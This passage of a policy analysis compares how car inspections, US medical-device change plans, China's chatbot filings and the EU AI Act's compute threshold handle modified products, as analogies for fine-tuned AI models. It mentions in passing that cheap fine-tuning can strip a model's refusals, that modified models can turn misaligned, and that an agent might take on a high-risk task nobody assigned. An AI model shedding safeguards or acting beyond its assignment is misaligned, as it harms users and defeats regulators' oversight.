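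The same chapter describes a problem closer to AI. Newer cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, which depend on software that a manufacturer can update remotely. A physical inspection cannot test these features, so warrant inspectors do not check them, though drivers may assume they do.

### Production caps and lapsed permits

Several countries accept less evidence about a vehicle if its maker builds only a few. Britain offers the basic IVA inspection to makers that build no more than 500 vehicles of a "family of types" a year worldwide, and New Zealand adopted a similar limit for its low volume code. The EU's Regulation 2018/858 allows small-series approval, which has easier requirements in some areas, for up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. A member state can also approve up to 250 a year for its own market.

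The United States has a narrower allowance for replicas of old cars. Under a 2015 law, a company that makes no more than 5,000 vehicles a year worldwide can sell up to 325 replicas of models at least 25 years old. The replicas are exempt from federal safety standards for complete vehicles, including those on crash protection, but parts such as tyres and glass must still meet their own standards. The company remains responsible for recalls.

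A cap on the number of cars limits the total harm, which depends roughly on how many cars there are, how far people drive each one, and the risk per kilometre. It doesn't make any individual car safer. A cap also suits small makers, which have few sales from which to pay for crash tests. The counting method matters a lot, because if Britain counted each variant separately instead of the whole family, a maker could avoid the limit by changing the trim every 500 cars.

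Counting copies would be almost meaningless for AI, since one copy on a company's servers can answer millions of people. A useful cap would have to limit users, sites or requests. The hospital supplier could keep to such a limit if it ran the model itself, but nobody could enforce one on an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

Germany focuses instead on the effect of a change. Under section 19 of its vehicle licensing regulations, a car's operating permit lapses automatically if the owner makes a change that alters the approved vehicle type, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens exhaust emissions or noise. The owner can avoid this by using parts separately approved for that car and following any conditions, which may include an inspection after fitting. Otherwise the car needs a new permit based on an expert's examination.

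The German rule is closer to what an AI regulator would want than the old British points system, because it covers small but dangerous changes. Adapters that a developer has tested with its own model might also be the equivalent of pre-approved parts. But the rule assumes that a competent person can foresee the danger, as a mechanic usually can when a wheel will rub against the brake hose. The dangers of fine-tuning are seldom so easy to foresee.

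### The missing crash data

Nobody seems to have published reliable crash rates for individually approved or modified vehicles in New Zealand, Britain, Sweden, Germany or Australia.

Even with such rates, a simple comparison with other cars would not show whether the modifications caused the accidents. People who modify their cars may be younger, drive further or take more risks, and they might have crashed just as often in standard cars.

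In its statement on the Skodas, LVVTA describes a 2009 crash that killed a passenger and that a coroner's inquest attributed to badly modified suspension. This case shows that a bad modification can kill, but not how often that happens or whether certification prevents it.

National statistics are not much more helpful. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that vehicle faults contribute to less than 4 per cent of serious crashes in New Zealand. Assuming that investigators find most of the faults, better inspections of any kind could therefore prevent only a small share of serious crashes. But the low percentage does not show that modified cars are safe. If 1 per cent of cars had dangerous modifications, and those cars had fault-related crashes at five times the rate of other cars, these crashes would still make up only about one in 500 serious crashes, too few to notice in the national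 total.

To measure the risk of modified cars properly, researchers would need to know how many are in use, how far people drive them, and which changes each crashed car had. American investigators have most of this information for homebuilt aircraft, but it is harder to get for cars. Many owners never report their changes, and hobby cars may spend most of the year in a garage. The changes also vary so much that an average would mean little, since hand controls for a disabled driver and a much larger engine carry different risks.

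Regulators have made little effort to measure safety effects either. New Zealand inspectors examine about five million vehicles a year, but the country has no data on whether cars without a valid warrant crash more often or more severely. Without such data for the larger scheme, it is unsurprising that nobody has measured the effect of 6,000 certificates.

Researchers could now make a start in New Zealand by matching crash reports with records of certified vehicles. LVVTA holds a file on each of these vehicles and passes details of some modifications to the national register. Researchers would still need to know how far each car had travelled and find a way to allow for differences between drivers. The records would also omit cars whose owners never sought a certificate, which may well be more dangerous.

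## AI that already needs approval: American medical devices and Chinese chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets the maker of an AI device get approval for changes it has not made yet, whereas car inspectors usually see a modification after somebody has made it. China requires companies to complete a government filing before they offer a chatbot to the public, with a lighter procedure for services that use a model already on file. The FDA assesses whether a product is safe and effective for a particular medical purpose, while the Chinese authorities are mainly concerned with what a service might tell the public.

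### When a changed device needs a new review

Software counts as a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA had authorised 1,451 devices that use AI by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year, according to a press release from the vendor Grayde ai, *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026).

Many devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker then needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the intended use. The threshold is lower for the highest-risk devices, which need full premarket approval and then a supplement to it for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers can go ahead with lesser changes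 if they document them.

These rules suit a pump that its maker redesigns every few years, but they are awkward for AI. A maker may want to retrain its model whenever new data come in, and each retraining could change accuracy enough to require a new submission.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Congress explicitly authorised them in December 2022. The FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the new version covers the same material, with a flowchart and example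 scenarios. The guidance is not binding, so a device maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA also intended to finalise guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but it does not appear to have done so before that fiscal year ended in September. Other countries are adopting the idea. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators agreed on principles for these plans in August 2026.

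### What a change plan contains

The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA authorises the two together. A plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change and the performance the device should reach afterwards. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will get the same version.
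- A protocol for making the changes. For each one, it explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests deal with those risks.

The FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. With few exceptions, it also cannot change the patients or conditions the device is approved for, because the FDA finds most such changes too hard to judge in advance.

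If reviewers are not satisfied with a plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. Revising a plan later generally requires a new submission.

### How makers test their updates

The maker has to test each update on data not used to train the model, generally from different hospitals. The FDA gives the example of an imaginary intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The update passes only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Comparing each update with the original device, rather than with the previous update, prevents small losses of sensitivity from adding up to a large one.

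An update that passes can go out without the FDA seeing it first. The maker records the results in its own files, updates the label and informs users. The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and summarise the device's current performance. It also asks makers whether users can decline an update and whether they can restore the previous version.

The FDA is strict about how makers carry out a planned change. In another of its examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker must then file a new submission, even though its plan included the change. A maker that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" product, which the FDA can seize.

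Unexpected improvements can also fall outside a plan. If the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do, the maker needs a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

If a manufacturer claims that its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan, federal law requires it to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, not a version updated under the plan. A similar rule would be useful for AI models modified several times. Each modifier would have to compare its version with the last one an independent tester had examined, even if others had changed the model since.

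There seems to be no official count of devices with change plans and no study of how well updated devices perform. Researchers could at least count the plans, since the FDA wants makers to describe them in public summaries. Measuring performance would be harder because makers normally keep the test results. They also judge for themselves whether an update passes, using tests and criteria set by the FDA.

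### When an outsider becomes a manufacturer

A change plan covers what the maker does. For anyone else who works on a device, the FDA distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. According to a summary by RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, servicing is repair or maintenance that returns a device to its original use, while remanufacturing significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use.

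The distinction matters a great deal because a company that remanufactures a device takes on regulatory obligations like those of the original maker, according to *The Fixx*, a briefing from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. FDA presentation slides list changes to a device's control mechanism, operating principle or energy type among those most likely to count as remanufacturing. Whoever does the work must consider each change and the cumulative effect of all of them, and document the reasons for deciding whether it is remanufacturing.

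The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* has a flowchart for changes to parts and materials, but the agency warns against using it for software and gives examples instead. The consultancy RegDesk describes one example from an earlier draft, adding a remote control so that clinicians can operate a device from elsewhere. The FDA would treat that as remanufacturing because it introduces new risks.

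Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) casts doubt on whether the FDA can enforce the distinction well. Servicers judge for themselves whether their work counts as remanufacturing, and the FDA does not routinely inspect them because they do not have to register. They also lack the maker's confidential specifications, so they may be unable to tell whether they have significantly changed those specifications. The installers of Swissair's entertainment system had much the same problem with the MD-11's wiring.

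### A scan reader retrained twice

In one of the FDA's examples, a device reads chest X-rays and moves those that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its change plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to raise its sensitivity and to extend the device to more makes of X-ray machine.

Suppose the device originally detects 85 per cent of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90 (both figures are invented). If the maker retrains the model on new images, reaches 90 per cent on the test set, and shows that results from the added machines are equivalent to those from the old ones, it can release the update straight away.

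The maker then uses the same images to teach the model to spot a collapsed lung as well. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the maker must still go back to the FDA because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs.

A hospital that owns the device might obtain the model and retrain it on its own X-rays because many of its patients have unusual anatomy after surgery. The hospital could not rely on the maker's plan. It would probably also have remanufactured the device, because the FDA would normally require a new submission for retraining that alters accuracy, even from the maker. The retrained model might work better for surgical patients and worse for everyone else. The hospital might not find out, because it lacks the maker's test images and does not have to show the FDA its results before deciding that the change was minor.

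Yet the maker could lawfully have done the same retraining without a new submission. A plan can allow local versions if it describes the conditions that justify them and how the maker will test each one. The FDA's ventilator example includes retraining for particular sites. Developers of general-purpose models could offer something similar through their fine-tuning services, with a fixed set of tests that every customer's version must pass. This would not work for open-weight models unless modifiers ran the tests themselves.

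Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

### When the underlying model changes

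Change plans work best for devices with a narrow task and a clear measure of success, such as the share of misplaced tubes detected. A language model is harder to cover, because retraining may alter its behaviour on subjects no one thought to test. Change plans for such models are largely untried. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

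The hospital supplier's model might not count as a device, since it drafts letters and does not diagnose patients. If it began recommending doses, the case for calling it one would be stronger. The FDA has not clearly defined the boundary. It published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but Covington complains that the paper does not explain which functions are devices.

If the supplier's product were a device, the original developer could change it without the supplier doing anything, because a developer that offers its model through an API may update it at any time. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of responses, from a note in the device maker's records to FDA authorisation before the update takes effect. The FDA has also asked how device makers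 should detect such updates. Covington mentions contracts with the developer as one possibility.

The FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished product, whoever trained the model inside it. To help, the agency has suggested voluntary "master files". A model developer would send confidential information to the FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. This would avoid part of the problem with aircraft modifications, because a reviewer could see the original developer's information even if the modifier could not. However, developers could decline to take part, and a file would soon be out of date unless they revised it with each new version.

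The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating benchmark tests or having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, is sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), writing that the FDA has made similar suggestions before but has been reluctant to accept the trade in practice. Lenz adds that current quality rules call for new checks after a design change, whereas a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger them.

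None of this is policy yet. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

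### China's filing and registration

China's rules depend on who can use a service, not on what it is for. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". In practice, the requirement covers most chatbots open to the public. The measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

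Before chatbots, the trigger already applied to recommendation algorithms in 2022 and to synthetic text, voices and images in 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The 2023 rules on synthetic media also require companies that supply the underlying technology to file their algorithms, so a developer may have duties of its own even if another company runs the service.

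China's cybersecurity standards committee described the security assessment in a 2024 document, which has since been replaced by a national standard. The provider, or a firm it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. People judge a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of sampled questions that it should answer. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and, last, inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine.

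The provider submits its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and a successful application ends in a national filing. The provider must complete this filing before launch, so it effectively needs permission.

The lighter procedure, registration with the local office, is for applications and functions that "directly call filed models via APIs or other means", according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which summarises a CAC notice. A travel company whose app has a chatbot that sends customers' questions to a filed model would normally register.

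| Period | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Total to the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| of which in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total to the end of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The figures for early 2026 come from two Digital Policy Alert reports, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and based on CAC notices. The last row adds them to the earlier totals. Registrations more than quadrupled in 2025, from 105 to 435, while filings grew about two and a half times. Both are unevenly spread, with more than 200 filed models and 147 registered applications in Beijing alone in January 2026, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

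### Where a fine-tuned chatbot falls

The CAC's notices give no separate rule for fine-tuned models, so whether these models need a full filing depends on what "directly call" means. A company that downloads a filed open-weight model, fine-tunes it and offers the result to the public is running a model with different weights, not calling the filed one. On the most natural reading, the company needs its own full filing, however small the change.

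It is less clear whether a company can use the lighter route if it fine-tunes a model through the original developer's API. The company still sends its questions to the developer's computers, but the answers come from a derivative that the developer never put through the assessment. Since the assessment is based on a model's answers, it would make little sense to allow this, but the notices do not rule it out.

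Unlike a compute threshold, this approach covers fine-tuning that costs a few cents. It is less strict about changes that leave the weights alone. A company can give a filed model a new personality through a prompt, connect it to a database of quack remedies and still count as calling the model directly. The local office may look into this, but the category is based on the assumption that the filed model is the main source of risk.

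China has a way to trace registered services to their original models. In its notices, the CAC tells providers to display either the name and filing number of the filed model they use or the service's own registration number. Someone who learns of a fault in a model can therefore look for the services that depend on it, which is harder for homebuilt aircraft registered under their builders' names.

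### What sets off a new review

The two regimes treat the same change quite differently:

| Change | American medical device | Chinese public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Maker retrains the model as planned | No new submission if the update passes the agreed tests | No equivalent of a change plan |
| Maker makes an important unplanned change | New submission, usually | Provider repeats its own security assessment |
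| Outsider fine-tunes the model | Outsider probably becomes a manufacturer | Outsider probably needs a full filing |
| Outsider builds a product on the unchanged model | The finished product needs authorisation if it is a device | Local registration |

The entry on important changes in China comes from the 2024 assessment document, which told providers to reassess a model after a major update or upgrade but left them to organise this themselves. A company that has filed its model therefore has considerable freedom to retrain it, while an outsider who makes a much smaller change may have to start the process from the beginning. American device makers have less freedom but can know in advance which updates they may release. The EU has borrowed the American idea for high-risk AI systems, where changes the provider planned and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial.

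Both regimes make whoever modifies a model responsible for the modified version, but both might fail to cover the hospital supplier. Its model for writing discharge letters may not count as a medical device in the United States, and in China a tool that only doctors use is probably not a service to the public. The model could therefore write a dangerous discharge letter without regulators in either country ever having examined it.

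Neither country has shown that its system makes modified models safer. In the United States, companies keep test results in their own files, and China's counts do not measure how many services operate without a filing or how filed ones behave after an update. China completed 446 filings in 2025, little more than one a day, while people publish derivatives of Qwen alone at a far higher rate. Most of those derivatives will never become public services in China or medical devices.

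## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the finished products that companies build with them. A modifier may come under either. For models, the main test is how much computation the modifier used, while for systems it is mostly the product's purpose.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it in the EU under its own name. If the hospital supplier sells its fine-tuned model, it might be the provider of a new model or just a customer using an old one. The Act doesn't settle which. It comes closest in Recital 97, one of the explanatory remarks that precede its articles, which mentions that models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under Recital 109, a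 modifier's duties should cover only the modification. Neither recital specifies how large a change makes a new model, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that the burden could fall on the original provider, the modifier or both.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models). The Commission uses training compute as the indicator of such a change, so a modifier counts as a provider if it uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model.

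The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It is less clear how firm the one-third figure is. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion" and require a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's published questions and answers say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third. Under the guidelines' wording, a change that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. The wording in the questions and answers rules this out, and most modifiers will presumably rely on it.

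### Calculating the threshold

A company may estimate compute by any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent. For many language models, the guidelines offer a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token.

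A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares three modifications of this model. The last column assumes, as the guidelines do, that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50 per cent utilisation.

| Modification | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold | Time on one chip |
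|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplier's 5,000 letters, at 1,000 tokens each | 5 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1/1,000,000 | 70 minutes |
| Large fine-tuning collection | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/5,000 | 10 days |
| Continued training up to the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 135 years |

If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and reaching the threshold takes one-third as many tokens as the original developer used. Hardly any fine-tuning uses close to that many. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

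### When nobody knows the original figure

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models, it is one-third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose.

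These substitutes are nearly always stricter than the real threshold. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had kept its token count secret, the threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. The hospital supplier would still be far below it, but a company that continued a model's general training on a very large medical dataset might cross it.

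Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out the original figure, but the Act does little to help them. Developers must document their computational resources and give this information to the authorities on request. They must also inform companies that build on their models, but the Commission's summary of this duty covers intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, and does not mention compute. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may be able to work out a threshold that the modifier cannot.

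### What a modifier must do above the threshold

For most models, the duties are light. The new provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its model free of charge under an open-source licence and publishes the weights and certain other information does not have to document the modification or appoint a representative.

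These rules don't require the modifier to show that the model is safe. The modifier must document how it tested its changes and what the results were, but no minimum score applies. Even if the hospital supplier crossed the threshold, it could comply by accurately recording that its model answered more questions about lethal doses than the original did.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties can also apply if a modifier trains an ordinary model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model starts at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would reach the threshold after another 3.7 × 10²⁴, or nearly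 9 trillion tokens of further training.

### The original developer's own changes

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission considers a model to begin with its first large training run, and it treats everything the developer later does to it, before or after release, as part of developing the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, concludes from this that the developer's own fine-tuning never produces a new model, however much compute it uses.

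The developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. Unlike an American device maker, it does not need an agreed plan or a new submission for an important change.

Fine-tuning through an API makes the two kinds of change harder to tell apart. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and it lists control over the weights as an important factor in a footnote to the guidelines. If the hospital supplier uploads its letters to the original developer's service and never holds the weights, the developer may count as the one who made the change. The developer would then have to account for thousands of customers' versions as part of its own model's lifecycle, and the guidelines do not explain how.

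### Why the Commission counts compute

A modifier can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts, usually from numbers it already has, whereas a rule based on behaviour would require testing. The threshold also keeps the number of providers small. Before the guidelines took effect, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Without a threshold for modifiers, the same duties might have extended to the makers of the hundreds of thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face, many of whom are individuals and small firms.

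The Commission made the threshold relative for fairness. Training a large model on a given set of documents takes more compute than training a small one, so those modifying large models would reach a fixed limit with fewer documents.

The Commission's other reason is that the original developer of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will affect that risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse, because the developer of an open-weight model knows that somebody will remove its refusals and can try the same thing before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Accidental effects are much harder to foresee, because they depend on training data that the developer never sees. If the original model has no systemic risk, these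 rules don't require its developer to consider deliberate misuse or accidental effects.

### Where the threshold fails

The most familiar objection to the one-third rule is that fine-tuning with very little compute can remove safeguards. The rule also has weaknesses even if one accepts compute as a rough measure of capability.

The threshold rises with the size of the original model. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier could use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to change it without becoming a provider. That is almost 17 times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. Modifiers of the most powerful models therefore have the most freedom. If the same modifier could not find out or estimate the original figure, its threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 times lower. It is hard to see why the public's protection should depend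 so much on what the modifier knows.

The rule is also difficult to apply when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 per cent of the original training compute, together they add 90 per cent, yet each can argue that it stayed below the one-third threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether later companies must count the earlier ones' work. American aviation rules, by contrast, require the FAA to consider earlier relevant changes together with the new one.

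Merging models is awkward for the one-third rule because it takes almost no computation. When the Commission adds up a model's compute to decide whether it has systemic risk, it includes the training of all the weights that went into a merger. Someone who used a desktop computer to merge two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would have a model with a total of 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. It is unclear whether the second model's training also counts towards the one-third test. If it does, a hobbyist could become the provider of a model with systemic risk in an afternoon, but otherwise merging is exempt in practice, however much it changes the model.

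The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop. The guidelines base the one-third figure on an "expectation" that that much training will change a model significantly, and they cite no experiment to support it.

### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of alternatives. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing what the original and the modified model do, and describe two ways to do it.

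The method they prefer compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests the original and the derivative in four broad areas of ability, gives each model a level in every area, and adds up the differences. If the original's levels are 4, 5, 3 and 6 and the derivative's are 4, 4, 3 and 8 (invented figures), the distance between them is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The derivative would count as a new model if the distance exceeded a fixed threshold. Distances add up along a chain of modifiers, as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones, so a regulator could see how far a model had drifted from the original even if no single modifier had changed it much.

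The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA. It looks at how much probability each model gives to each option and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance, since two models that are usually right will often agree anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.6, the result is 0.75. A value of 1 means the models behave identically, and 0 means they are no more alike than two unrelated models of the same accuracy. This method can detect narrow changes that don't change the overall profile, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks.

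Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. That preference is questionable for safety, because a model that has become misaligned or stopped refusing harmful requests may be as capable as before. The researchers recognise that a model's "propensities", and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work. Until someone does it, capability profiles would miss these changes, which is also the main weakness of the compute threshold.

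They also considered whether easily measured indicators such as compute, cost or the amount of data could replace testing, and concluded that nobody can know without experiments. A researcher would take one common method, such as fine-tuning with adapters, vary the amount of fine-tuning across several models, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If compute predicted the change well, a regulator could use the results to set a compute threshold. A single threshold for all methods seems unlikely to work, because some methods achieve the same change with much less compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

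The study proposes no threshold for behaviour or compute and treats the choice as a matter of policy. It rejects the idea of having the original developer promise in advance that its model will stay within certain limits after a given amount of fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could support such a promise and doubt that one will appear soon.

### High-risk systems

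The Act's rules on high-risk systems can catch modifiers who have used hardly any compute. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online text, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of three cases:

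- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although it can agree by contract that someone else will carry out the duties.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

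A company can trigger the rule on changed purposes without changing the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has then become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how these rules are interpreted, supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, but its examples are still useful.

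It is sometimes unclear whether a company has changed an AI system's purpose. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant, which people in the personnel department then use to summarise CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. An AI agent could also start performing a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it, which would make it hard to identify who changed its purpose.

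Substantial modification is equally hard to define. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants, then feeds it attendance records to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. Those changes are probably substantial modifications. Retraining the tool each year on recent applications, which might shift its accuracy for different groups, is less clearly one, as is lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. The answer depends partly on what the vendor foresaw, because customers are free to make the changes it described in its first assessment. If it described few, customers have to carry out new assessments themselves.

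A change to one AI system can also affect another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm was tuned to the old scores, so it may now perform worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should have noticed the effect on the alarm.

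These rules probably do not apply to the hospital supplier either, because drafting discharge letters does not appear to be a listed purpose. Its model would be high-risk only if it became a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

### Help from the original provider

When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer that system's provider but must cooperate with the modifier. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, specifies what this cooperation involves. Where relevant, the original provider must give the modifier sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

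The installers of Swissair's entertainment system lacked similar help. But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could do that with one line in its terms of use, and cautious developers have strong reason to. Modifiers who ignored the line would then have to prove compliance without the developer's help.

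A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on what information and assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this will work for an open-weight model that thousands of companies have downloaded without contacting its developer.

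### A ban that applies at any level of compute

The Omnibus also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produce such images. Somebody who fine-tunes an image generator to make fake pornography of real people and puts it on the market therefore breaks the law, however little training it took.

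The explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests how far the original developer's responsibility goes. The developer's safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", a phrase the text does not define. If fine-tuning counts as significant, the developer of an open-weight model need not ensure before release that its safeguards withstand fine-tuning, which no known safeguard can do. It may still have to take reasonable corrective measures once it learns of misuse.

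### When the duties apply

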